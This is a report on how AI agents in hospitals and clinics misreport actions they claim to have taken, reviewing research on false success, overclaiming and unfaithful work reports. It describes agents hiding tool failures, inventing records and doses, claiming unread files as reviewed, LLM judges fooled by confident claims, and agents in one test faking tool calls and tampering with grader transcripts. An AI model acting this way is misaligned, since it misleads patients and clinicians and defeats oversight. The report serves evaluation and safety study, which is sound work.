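# Checking AI Agents' Claimed Actions in Mental-Health and Clinical Services

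## What it means for a care agent to report a task done

Hospitals and clinics have begun to let AI agents do tasks for patients, such as booking an appointment, sending a referral or passing on a request for a repeat prescription. An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. When the agent finishes or gives up, it usually tells the patient or a clinician what it did, or records it in the patient's notes. A completion claim is a statement by the agent that it has carried out an action. Such a claim can be false, and the reader often has no way to tell.

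Suppose a psychiatric ward discharges a patient, and the ward's agent sends the patient this message: "I have referred you to the community team and booked you for Tuesday at 10." (The community team is the nurses, psychiatrists and social workers who treat people with mental illness outside hospital.) The message contains two claims, and either can be true without the other. The appointment may be in the clinic's calendar even though the referral, the request for the team to take on the patient, was never sent.

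### The software behind the sentence

To book the appointment, the agent has to issue a tool call, a structured request to another program that names an operation and fills in fields such as the patient's number, the clinic and the start time. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026), an evaluation of an appointment-booking agent, counted a call as accurate only if the agent had picked the right tool and given it the right values, including the format of the slot's identifier and the conversion of dates. Dates are easy to get wrong. The agent has to convert "Tuesday" into a calendar date, and if it picks the wrong Tuesday, it can still get an ordinary success reply for an appointment a week late.

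The call goes, directly or through other programs, to an electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, orders and results. The largest American supplier is Epic, which has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market and counts more than 325 million patients with records in its software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Products from different makers can exchange data through FHIR, the common standard for reading and writing health records such as orders, referrals and appointments. FHIR treats a referral and an appointment as separate types of record, so the ward agent's one sentence depends on at least two records.

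The system of record for a given fact is the database that an organisation treats as authoritative. For "Tuesday at 10", it is the community clinic's appointment book. Neither the ward's copy of the booking nor the agent's transcript is enough to confirm the booking.

The agent's message to the patient is text from a language model, generated separately from any call to the booking software. Unless a developer has built in a check, nothing ensures that the message matches the software's reply. The software may not have replied, or the agent may not have called it at all.

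### Six stages of "done"

Somebody could call the task done at any of at least six points between the agent's first attempt and a conversation with a community nurse.

| Stage | "I have referred you to the community team" | "…and booked you for Tuesday at 10" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts the action | It issues a tool call to create a referral | It issues a tool call for the slot |
| The software accepts the request | The ward's EHR returns a success reply | The scheduling program returns a success reply |
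| The database saves the record | The referral stands in the patient's record | The clinic's appointment book shows the patient at 10 on the right Tuesday |
| The recipient receives it | The referral appears in the team's inbox | The clinic's staff and the patient both have the time and place |
| The recipient accepts it | The team agrees to take the patient on | The clinic keeps the slot and the patient agrees to come |
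| The care takes place | The team starts to look after the patient | Patient and clinician meet |

Whether a report is true can depend on which stage the task has reached. If the referral is in the team's inbox but nobody has opened it, "I have referred you" is true in the same sense as when a family doctor has posted a referral letter. The patient will probably take it to mean that the team is expecting them, which is false. If the team turns the referral down, perhaps because the patient lives outside its area, the sentence is still literally true but is no use to the patient.

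A task can also stall earlier, because EHRs commonly hold a referral or an order as a draft until a clinician signs it. An agent that saves such a draft gets a success reply for the save, even though the referral or order is still unsigned.

A patient deciding whether to ring someone relies on what the agent's report leads them to expect, so it is not enough for the report to be literally true. The agent can easily make its report hard to misread by saying what stage the task has reached, as in "The referral is in the community team's inbox and they have not answered yet."

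Clay Bavor, co-founder of the AI agent company Sierra, said in November 2026 that one of its agents had doubled mammogram scheduling in an outreach effort. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) pointed out that he did not say how many people had the scan. The article proposed separate counts of the patients who were eligible, those the agent reached, those who accepted a slot and those who completed the exam. It also noted that a patient may have a booking but still need an order that another office has yet to send. Sierra charges only when its agent gets the agreed result, and Bavor's examples of results included successful appointments and referrals, so a buyer who wants to pay for scans has to write that into the contract.

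Even the word "reached" is ambiguous. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an agent that telephoned patients to give them normal mammogram results. The paper reports that the agent "reached 11,000 patients", but it connected with 5,019 of them and completed a full conversation with 2,734. If software had recorded "patient informed of result" after every attempt, more than half of those entries would have been unsupported.

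### Four kinds of claim

What counts as evidence depends on what the agent claims to have done. An agent that says "I have booked you for Tuesday at 10" is claiming to have changed a record. This is the easiest kind of claim to test, since the appointment is either in the clinic's book or not.

When a care agent says "I have told the on-call nurse that you are out of medication," it is claiming that it sent a message to a person. A server log can show that the message went out, but only a response from the nurse can show that she read it and is handling the problem.

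Claims of observation or counselling are harder to verify. An agent that monitors a ward through sensors might record "checked at 3 a.m., patient asleep", and one that talks with patients might record "went through the safety plan", meaning the patient's written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to call in a suicidal crisis. Looking in on a patient doesn't change the appointment book, and sometimes the only trace of the act is the report of it. Agents that work by text or voice can leave a transcript, which lets a reviewer see whether the safety plan came up but doesn't establish whether the patient took any of it in.

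An agent may also make a promise, such as "I will check on you tomorrow," which is neither true nor false when the patient reads it. Someone can, however, check right away whether anything exists that would make it happen, such as a scheduled call or an entry on a named nurse's task list. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it has no such mechanism, but it can still produce the sentence. Other agents can keep such a promise. Bavor said the mammogram agent let patients ask for a call back at a particular time.

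Real messages mix different kinds of statements. In "I've let the team know and they'll ring you tonight," the agent claims to have messaged the team and promises that they will call, though they may not have read the message.

### False reports, bad judgement and honest failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the actual state of the software it was working on. The definition doesn't depend on intent. If an agent reports a booking that wasn't made, that is a false success whether the agent misread an error message or never tried to book.

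An agent can fail a patient badly without making a false report. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing health agents, the most common safety shortcoming was recognising suicidal thoughts but leaving out crisis resources such as the US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. This happened with the weakest open-weight models, while agents built on stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoided it. The omission is an error of clinical judgement, and since the agent never claimed to have given the number, there is no completion claim to check. An agent can also report truthfully that it has done the wrong thing. The ward agent might correctly report booking an appointment for Tuesday at 10 when the patient needed a home visit within a day. Checking the appointment book would confirm the booking but wouldn't show that the patient needed something else.

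An honest report of failure is different again, such as "I could not book Tuesday because the clinic's system did not respond." Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, observe that an agent can fail twice, once when its tool fails and again when it reports success without evidence. The first failure doesn't have to lead to the second. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a failure honestly when the tool's reply declared it, and that most fabrication occurred when the reply did not declare the failure. The patient has no appointment in either case, but a patient who is told about the failure can call the clinic.

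A service that penalises every reported failure and never checks a reported success would reward the wrong behaviour. The Utah Office of AI Policy, which supervises trials of AI prescription refills, seems aware of a version of this problem. Under the rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat handing a case to a human as the tool working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

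### What agents do in health services in late 2026

Agents act most freely in scheduling. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced that its Connect Health agents could handle incoming patient calls on their own, including outside office hours. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that a caller can book an appointment, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation. Amazon says that the agents give no clinical advice and that they transfer callers to staff if the call is urgent or if the caller is frustrated or asks for a person.

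Other deployments already handle many appointments. By March 2026, patients at Ochsner Health had rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments with Epic's assistant Emmie, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that an agent managed more than half of all appointments that patients made by phone at WellSpan's primary care practices. The booking site Zocdoc has opened its service to patients' own AI agents (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*), so the agent that tells a patient "you're booked" may be one that the clinic did not choose and cannot inspect.

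Agents also work closer to nursing. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line, which patients call with symptoms and worries, to all eight of its North Carolina sites. The pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*.

Agents usually write clinical documents as drafts for a clinician to review. Epic's charting tool listens to the visit, drafts the note and prepares other documentation for the clinician to check. Epic is also giving hospitals a platform to build their own agents. The platform is due to be widely available in 2027.

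Prescriptions fall in between, and Utah's trials loosen physician approval in stages. The AI may refill only what a physician has already prescribed. In the first phase, a physician reviews every refill before it reaches a pharmacist; in the second, the AI may send it to the pharmacist directly. Each refill still has a physician's approval, but in the second phase that approval can come through a protocol that physicians set in advance, so a refill can count as "approved by a physician" even if no physician has read it.

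The best-known of these trials, run by the company Doctronic, was still in its first phase in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the company's own physicians did the reviewing. The figures also measure only the AI's judgement, not whether approved refills arrived at the pharmacy.

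In a parallel trial, Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to refill existing, non-controlled medicines for stable patients, including common treatments for depression and anxiety. The AI asks a few questions about how the patient is doing, and cases with any sign of suicidality or mania go to a clinician at once. Under the schedule in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before completion and the next 1,000 afterwards, with monthly random samples from then on. So from the 251st request onward, a patient could read that a refill has gone to the pharmacy before any clinician has reviewed the request.

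Ardic (2026) reviewed the literature on clinical AI agents and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

Deans (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, expects the first autonomous tasks to be lower-risk ones. Services have so far divided work in roughly this way, with clinicians approving clinical work and agents handling administrative work alone. Booking counts as administrative, but an appointment may be the only treatment scheduled for someone who has just left a psychiatric ward. An agent working under the scheduling arrangements above could book that appointment, fail to book it or misreport the booking without any clinician having to approve the step.

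## How AI agents come to report work they have not done

A ward agent may tell a patient "I have referred you to the community team" without having completed the referral. It may never have called the referral software, or the call may have failed and the agent ignored the error. It may have sent only one of two required forms, or looked up the patient's record and changed nothing. It may also have saved a draft and taken the success reply as proof that the team had the referral. The patient cannot tell from the message whether any of these failures occurred. Most of the evidence on them comes from simulated customer service and from programming, where researchers can compare an agent's words with a full log of its actions.

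### Missing calls and failed calls

Sometimes an agent agrees to do something and then doesn't do it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and manually reviewed 131 of the airline transcripts. In 7 of the 32 transcripts from GPT-5, the customer said yes to a transfer or a cancellation and the agent never issued the tool call. The test itself caused some cases of this kind, because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message as the "yes" and left the agent no turn to act. A real patient could similarly close the chat window after agreeing to a booking.

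In other cases, an agent's tool call fails and the agent leaves the failure out of its report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks built around broken tools and missing or unhelpful files. When the tool for reading a file returned only errors, the agents on average answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of runs, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the researchers asked for a document that didn't exist, the agents invented one in 45% of runs, saved it to disk and did not disclose that they had invented it. The invented documents included medical records. One agent could not find a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and gave a specific number anyway.

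These results appear to conflict with *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, which found that agents were honest when a tool's reply stated the failure, because Guo and colleagues' tools also returned error messages. Answer format may explain part of the difference, since many of their tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When they removed this requirement, the rate of undisclosed failure fell by 23 to 40 percentage points in the three models they retested. Explicitly instructing agents to report problems also helped, but rates of 25 to 50% remained. A hospital form that accepts only "booked" or "cancelled" as an outcome could similarly lead an agent to leave a failed call unreported.

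An agent may also repair a failure without reporting the repair. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under various kinds of pressure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran into errors with an attachment. It wrote replacement content, attached the modified file and did not mention the substitution in its final report. If an agent did this with a referral letter, the clinic would receive a different letter from the one the doctor wrote.

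### Part of the work reported as the whole

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recounted to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents skip required work when nothing prevents them from doing it. Twelve models were given five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and each model ran each job 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The files always fitted within the amount of text the model could take in at once, and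 a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs.

In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of them. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models within a family did no better.

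The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but a user who is told this knows to check again.

Some agents delegate parts of a job to other agents that they start, called subagents. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate opened more files, but when their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent may repeat what a subagent told it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

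The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious jobs, such as reading ten years of a patient's psychiatric notes before discharge, rather than short ones like booking an appointment.

### An intermediate result taken as proof

An agent can do the work, check it and still claim more than the check showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between programmers and their agents. One agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a stand-in for the real program and said that it "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. Another agent submitted a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on described the previous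 version.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In the largest group of overstatements, 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete when something was still missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that failed under some condition the promise covered, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of success. Only 13 claims, or 3.8%, misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In this sample, agents exaggerated what a real action had achieved far more often than they invented one. However, the sample contains only errors that a user noticed, and an invented action may be harder to notice than a program that crashes.

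To estimate how often agents make false reports, the researchers examined 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels.

Users needed 4.3 more turns on average to sort out a claim once it was challenged. Programmers can run the program and see it fail, but a patient who reads that the community team will ring has no similar way to check, and may only start to wonder after several days without a call.

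### Reading the record without changing it

Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents often reported success on tasks they had failed in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. A program checks whether the agent changed the right data, and the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. In two of the four agent designs in the published runs, the agents never wrote "fail", so Advani discarded those designs as uninformative. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

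In the runs that ended in a false "success", the agent typically only looked things up. It fetched a list of payments, fetched it again, perhaps looked at the saved cards, and then declared the task complete without sending any request that could change something. A scheduling agent could similarly open the patient's record, retrieve Tuesday's free slots and report a booking it had not made. Its log would show several successful calls to the right system about the right patient, and a reviewer who skimmed it might well be satisfied.

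The share was higher on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%), so a simple task does not guarantee a true report. The 75.8% figure shows that the failure occurs in a setting where the labels don't depend on wording. But the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents do this now.

### How often a failed task ends in a claim of success

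Advani's larger and more recent data set comes from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program then compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The data set contains 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

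Advani used two lists of phrases to sort the failed runs. If the agent's last message contained something like "successfully" or "has been" and nothing like "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human", the run counted as a false success. The opposite pattern counted as an honest failure, and everything else as ambiguous. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

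Because the labels come partly from wording, they can count a true statement as a false success. If an agent issued a refund that company policy forbids, the run would fail, and the message "your refund has been processed" would count as a false success even though the refund had gone through. A human reader of the full transcripts agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of a sample of 200, but Advani had excluded the ambiguous runs from that sample.

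False success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom (15 of 442). The simulated telecom customer has some control over the phone and can see whether it works, while the airline customer has to take the agent's word for a refund. The telecom customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, and a clinic might hope for the same effect from patients who can see their own bookings.

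The result does not prove this explanation, which Advani treats as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain of its kind in the data, and its tasks also differed from those in the other domains. The phrase lists, which cover refunds, reservations and orders, may also suit shops and airlines better than phone repairs.

False success accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that it tended to explain why the action should have worked, although the agent could have checked whether it had.

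### Language models as judges

Many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether another model's work succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five kinds of prompt on about 300 customer-service runs. Performance was measured by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification.

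Confident language appears to have misled the judges. They rated failed runs as more complete when the agent ended by claiming success than when it ended by admitting failure. This kind of monitor is therefore likely to miss a failure if the agent claims success confidently enough.

Advani got better results with far simpler software, classifiers that weigh words and pairs of words in a transcript with no understanding of the task. On unfamiliar tasks, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If staff could review a tenth of all runs, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. It also relies on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Fifty to a hundred labelled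 examples of each kind from the new setting brought a simple version back up to around 0.8, so a clinic would have to collect and label its own examples.

On AppWorld, the judges scored at most 0.54 and the best classifier scored 0.95, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because every run in the test had failed. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time would have scored 0.5, so a low score doesn't show that a judge is bad. The classifier's 0.95 measures how well it separates false claims from honest failures, while a hospital needs to separate false claims from true ones.

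The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones can do better with a narrower question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the log of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims, and it caught 59.7% of them. When they had it check each claim against the log, guided by their list of typical errors, it caught 87.0%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures can't be compared with Advani's because the tests differ. Still, asking a judge whether the log supports a particular sentence seems more promising than asking whether the whole task went well, though the judge can be no more reliable than the log.

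### Reports made while the work is under way

Agents also report on unfinished tasks, and the software around them often uses those reports to decide whether to continue or stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents on tau2-bench to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed. They compared each tag with the actual state of the system.

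Four of the eleven models tested on the full set of telecom tasks usually left out the tag for the task's current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it, and their tags were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but in only 6 to 12% of messages in between. Among the models that did worst in mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the other 10 to 18% marked the task complete too early. After the researchers removed a formatting error, GPT-6 Astra's tags were always right in mid-task but right only 48.1% of the time after completion.

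Too much caution can also do harm. If an agent has booked an appointment but reports that it is still about to book it, a receptionist may book a second one. Reporting completion too early is worse, because the software may then end the task. In one telecom episode without a simulated customer, the agent had to get a phone's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 and declared the job done, and the program stopped.

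Wang and colleagues then built a scripted test with 12 scenarios from scheduling and customer support, so that they could ask for a report at any point. In one scenario, the agent had to move a meeting and then notify the participants, which is close to what a clinic's booking agent does. The agents in this test rarely named the wrong stage. More often, they left out the report or made the next tool call when they should have reported. Reminders, or a statement of the true stage in the instructions, did not generally solve the problem.

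### Corrupt success

A check on the end state can pass an agent that misled people during the task. Cao and colleagues call it corrupt success when the database ends up as it should but the agent broke a rule, skipped a required step or made something up. They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench. Depending on the model and domain, 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes were corrupt. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral the highest.

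In one run, Kimi K2 Thinking rebooked a passenger on the correct flight but told him it left at 5 p.m., when the departure time in the airline's data was 11 p.m. Checking the booking system would not have revealed the error. If an agent made the same mistake with a clinic appointment, the patient would come at the wrong time even though the clinic's schedule was correct.

In another case, an agent handed a customer off to a human colleague. The customer had insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent looked her up and the lookup returned "regular", but it still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the colleague. The agent received full marks on the benchmark because it had looked her up and changed nothing in the database. A crisis nurse who takes over from an agent relies on the same kind of summary, and an error about current medication or a previous suicide attempt could go unnoticed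 in the same way.

The 27 to 78% includes misquoted company policies, forbidden actions and ignored customer wishes, so it is not a rate of false completion claims. GPT-5 was also the judge that flagged the violations, including its own. The hand check of the 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 94% of them, so the judge raised few false alarms there, but the check did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. Corrupt successes are additional to Advani's false successes, because Advani counted only failed runs.

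### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety and other tests, with most major models. In 2026, some cards began to cover false claims of completed work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours OpenAI saw in coding work.

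Published figures suggest that newer models misreport their work much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found much lower rates of fabricated work than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

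A low rate on a developer's own test may not carry over to another job. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading account of its coverage in 40 of 100 runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. New releases also do not improve in every respect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often complies when the deploying organisation instructs it to assert something it knows to be false. A clinic could therefore cause false reports itself by instructing its agent to tell every caller "a nurse has seen your message". None of these figures comes from clinical work.

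### Mistake, training or deceit

The most innocent explanation is that the agent misjudges the state of the task. Wang and colleagues' results support this, because agents often reported less progress than they had made, which would be unlikely if their reports were meant only to make the work look finished. Tool errors can contribute to the misjudgement. Guo and colleagues point out that an error often reaches the model as ordinary text, with no rule about what to do next, so the agent may treat it as minor. But misjudgement cannot explain every case. Some of Guo and colleagues' logs contain the line "Dose found: None" shortly before a confident answer. In the 11 p.m. flight case, the model converted the time correctly in its reasoning and then gave the passenger the wrong one.

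Training may also lead agents to report work they have not done. Developers adjust a model by rewarding answers that a human or a program rates highly, and a grader who sees only the final report may prefer "all files reviewed" to "I reviewed 11 of 80". Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could go wrong. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a claim of it, so training rewards the claim. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports, in which case nothing teaches it that doing the work matters more than claiming to have done it, and the problem appears only on harder tasks.

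The best direct evidence for this account comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming. Pressure to cut costs may also contribute to overclaiming. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that developers push models to be concise to save money, and that models pushed too far do less than users asked without telling them.

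Deliberate deception is the hardest explanation to establish. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they found deception, but they define deception as any case in which the report implies success and the log does not, whatever the agent intended. A log that contains the correct fact shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model planned to mislead anyone. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception.

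Stronger evidence comes from an OpenAI security test in 2026, during which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and that agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts had tried out ways to tamper with them. Agents in the test were trying to win a score, unlike agents on a booking line, but the case shows that agents can forge the record of their actions as well as the summary.

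Researchers would have to vary one cause at a time to separate these explanations. For instance, they could train otherwise identical models with and without graders that inspect the log, or change only whether the agent expects anyone to check. The studies above did neither. The cause hardly matters for a false booking, because checking the clinic's appointment book reveals it whether the agent was mistaken or lying. The cause matters more when the only evidence is a log or note that the agent can write to, because a deceptive agent may not leave the usable record that an honest but confused one would.

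## What tests of clinical record agents check and leave unchecked

Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks, test agents on simulated medical records. They could show how often a clinical agent reports an order or booking that it hasn't made, but so far they have mainly measured whether agents can do the work. One benchmark, which several later studies reuse, does not save the agent's orders.

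### A simulated hospital record

A clinical agent benchmark starts with a server that holds patient records in FHIR format. The agent receives a task, such as checking a patient's last magnesium level and ordering a replacement if it is low. It then sends the server GET requests to read data and POST requests to create something new, such as an order. When the agent stops, a grader, often a short program, decides whether it did the task correctly.

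Physicians wrote the 300 tasks in *MedAgentBench* (2025), which draw on the records of about 100 patients. The agent has up to eight rounds, and in each it can read, write or finish. Five of the ten task categories may require it to write something, such as a blood pressure reading, a referral request, or an order for magnesium, potassium or a repeat blood test if the last result calls for one.

The benchmark's software never passes these POST requests on to the server, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start and saved orders would have to be cleared before the next run. The software checks only that each request is readable as JSON, the data format FHIR requests use, and then replies that the request succeeded. The paper discloses this, but the agent sees only the reply. The grader uses the transcript to check the orders the agent tried to place. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues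 (2026) confirmed in *Same Patient, Different Order* that the requests are not saved. Agents in their study sent 189 service requests, the FHIR record type for tests and referrals, and the server held none of them afterwards.

This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can write a correct order, but it can't show what the agent does when an order fails, because every readable order succeeds. An agent that ends with "order placed" is repeating the reply it received. The missing information matters because *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that agents mostly reported a failure honestly when the reply made it explicit.

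The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the benchmark's tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 after they rewrote the instructions and gave the agent a calculator and ready-made tools to replace hand-written web requests. They reached 98% by adding notes drawn from earlier failures. Some of those notes explain the benchmark's conventions. For example, one task calls for a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last result is over a year old, but doesn't specify what to do if the chart contains no result. The note gives the answer that the grader counts as correct. Chen and colleagues did not change how the benchmark handles writes, so even the 98% score reflects only whether requests were correct, not what a server would have saved.

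### The same task, five times

*MedAgentBench* scores one attempt per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 50 of its tasks, the first ten from each category that can involve a write, and ran each five times with identical inputs. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. They ran each model at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and 0.05 allows almost no randomness.

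The researchers then compared the orders themselves: whether the agent sent anything, what it sent, and to which address. They left out tasks in which none of the five runs produced an order.

| Number of tasks | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run produced an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
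| Some runs produced an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail result differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks, and in 26 of them the agent placed an order in some runs and not in others. The right answer was the same in all five runs of a task, so at least one run in each of the 26 must have been wrong. Ordering nothing is sometimes correct, so in a few of these tasks the error may be an unnecessary order instead of a missing one. The agent placed no order in 72 runs of the 26 tasks, and in 61 of those runs it declared itself finished.

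Some of the differences would matter to a patient. Given a blood pressure of 118/77, the agent stored the whole reading under the code for systolic pressure (the upper number) in one run. In another it stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and in a third it stored 77 there. In a different task, the agent ordered a gram of magnesium in one run and recorded a measurement instead in another.

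A FHIR server has a separate address for each type of record, but the agents sometimes sent a service request to the server's general address instead. To test whether this mattered, the researchers sent the same request to both addresses on a working copy of the server. The server created the order when the request went to the correct address, but rejected the request sent to the general address with the error "400 Bad Request". *MedAgentBench* would have reported success both times.

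A hospital agent that received the error might have corrected the address and tried again, but the agent in the test had no reason to. The false reply does not seem to have inflated the scores, because none of the 251 passing runs used an address the server would refuse. Because of that reply, however, the test does not show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal or what it would then have told the user.

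Pass-or-fail scoring also hid much of the variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at temperature 0.7, all five runs had the same result even though the orders differed. There were 38 such tasks across both models and temperatures. The agent failed every run in 36 of them, and in the other two it passed every run with orders that differed only in the wording of a label. The study therefore shows agents failing in inconsistent ways, but it includes no case of an agent passing every run while ordering different things.

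The rates do not generalise, because both models were small and had to write raw web requests, which Chen and colleagues had found error-prone. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might show none of these problems. They chose small models because a hospital can run them on its own hardware when patient data is not allowed to leave the building.

Such a hospital could not rely on setting the temperature to zero either. On the researchers' own machine, that setting made every repeat identical as long as the server handled one request at a time. When it handled several together, as it would with many clinicians at work, the text varied in 4 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and setting. The researchers saw differences there in wording but not in orders.

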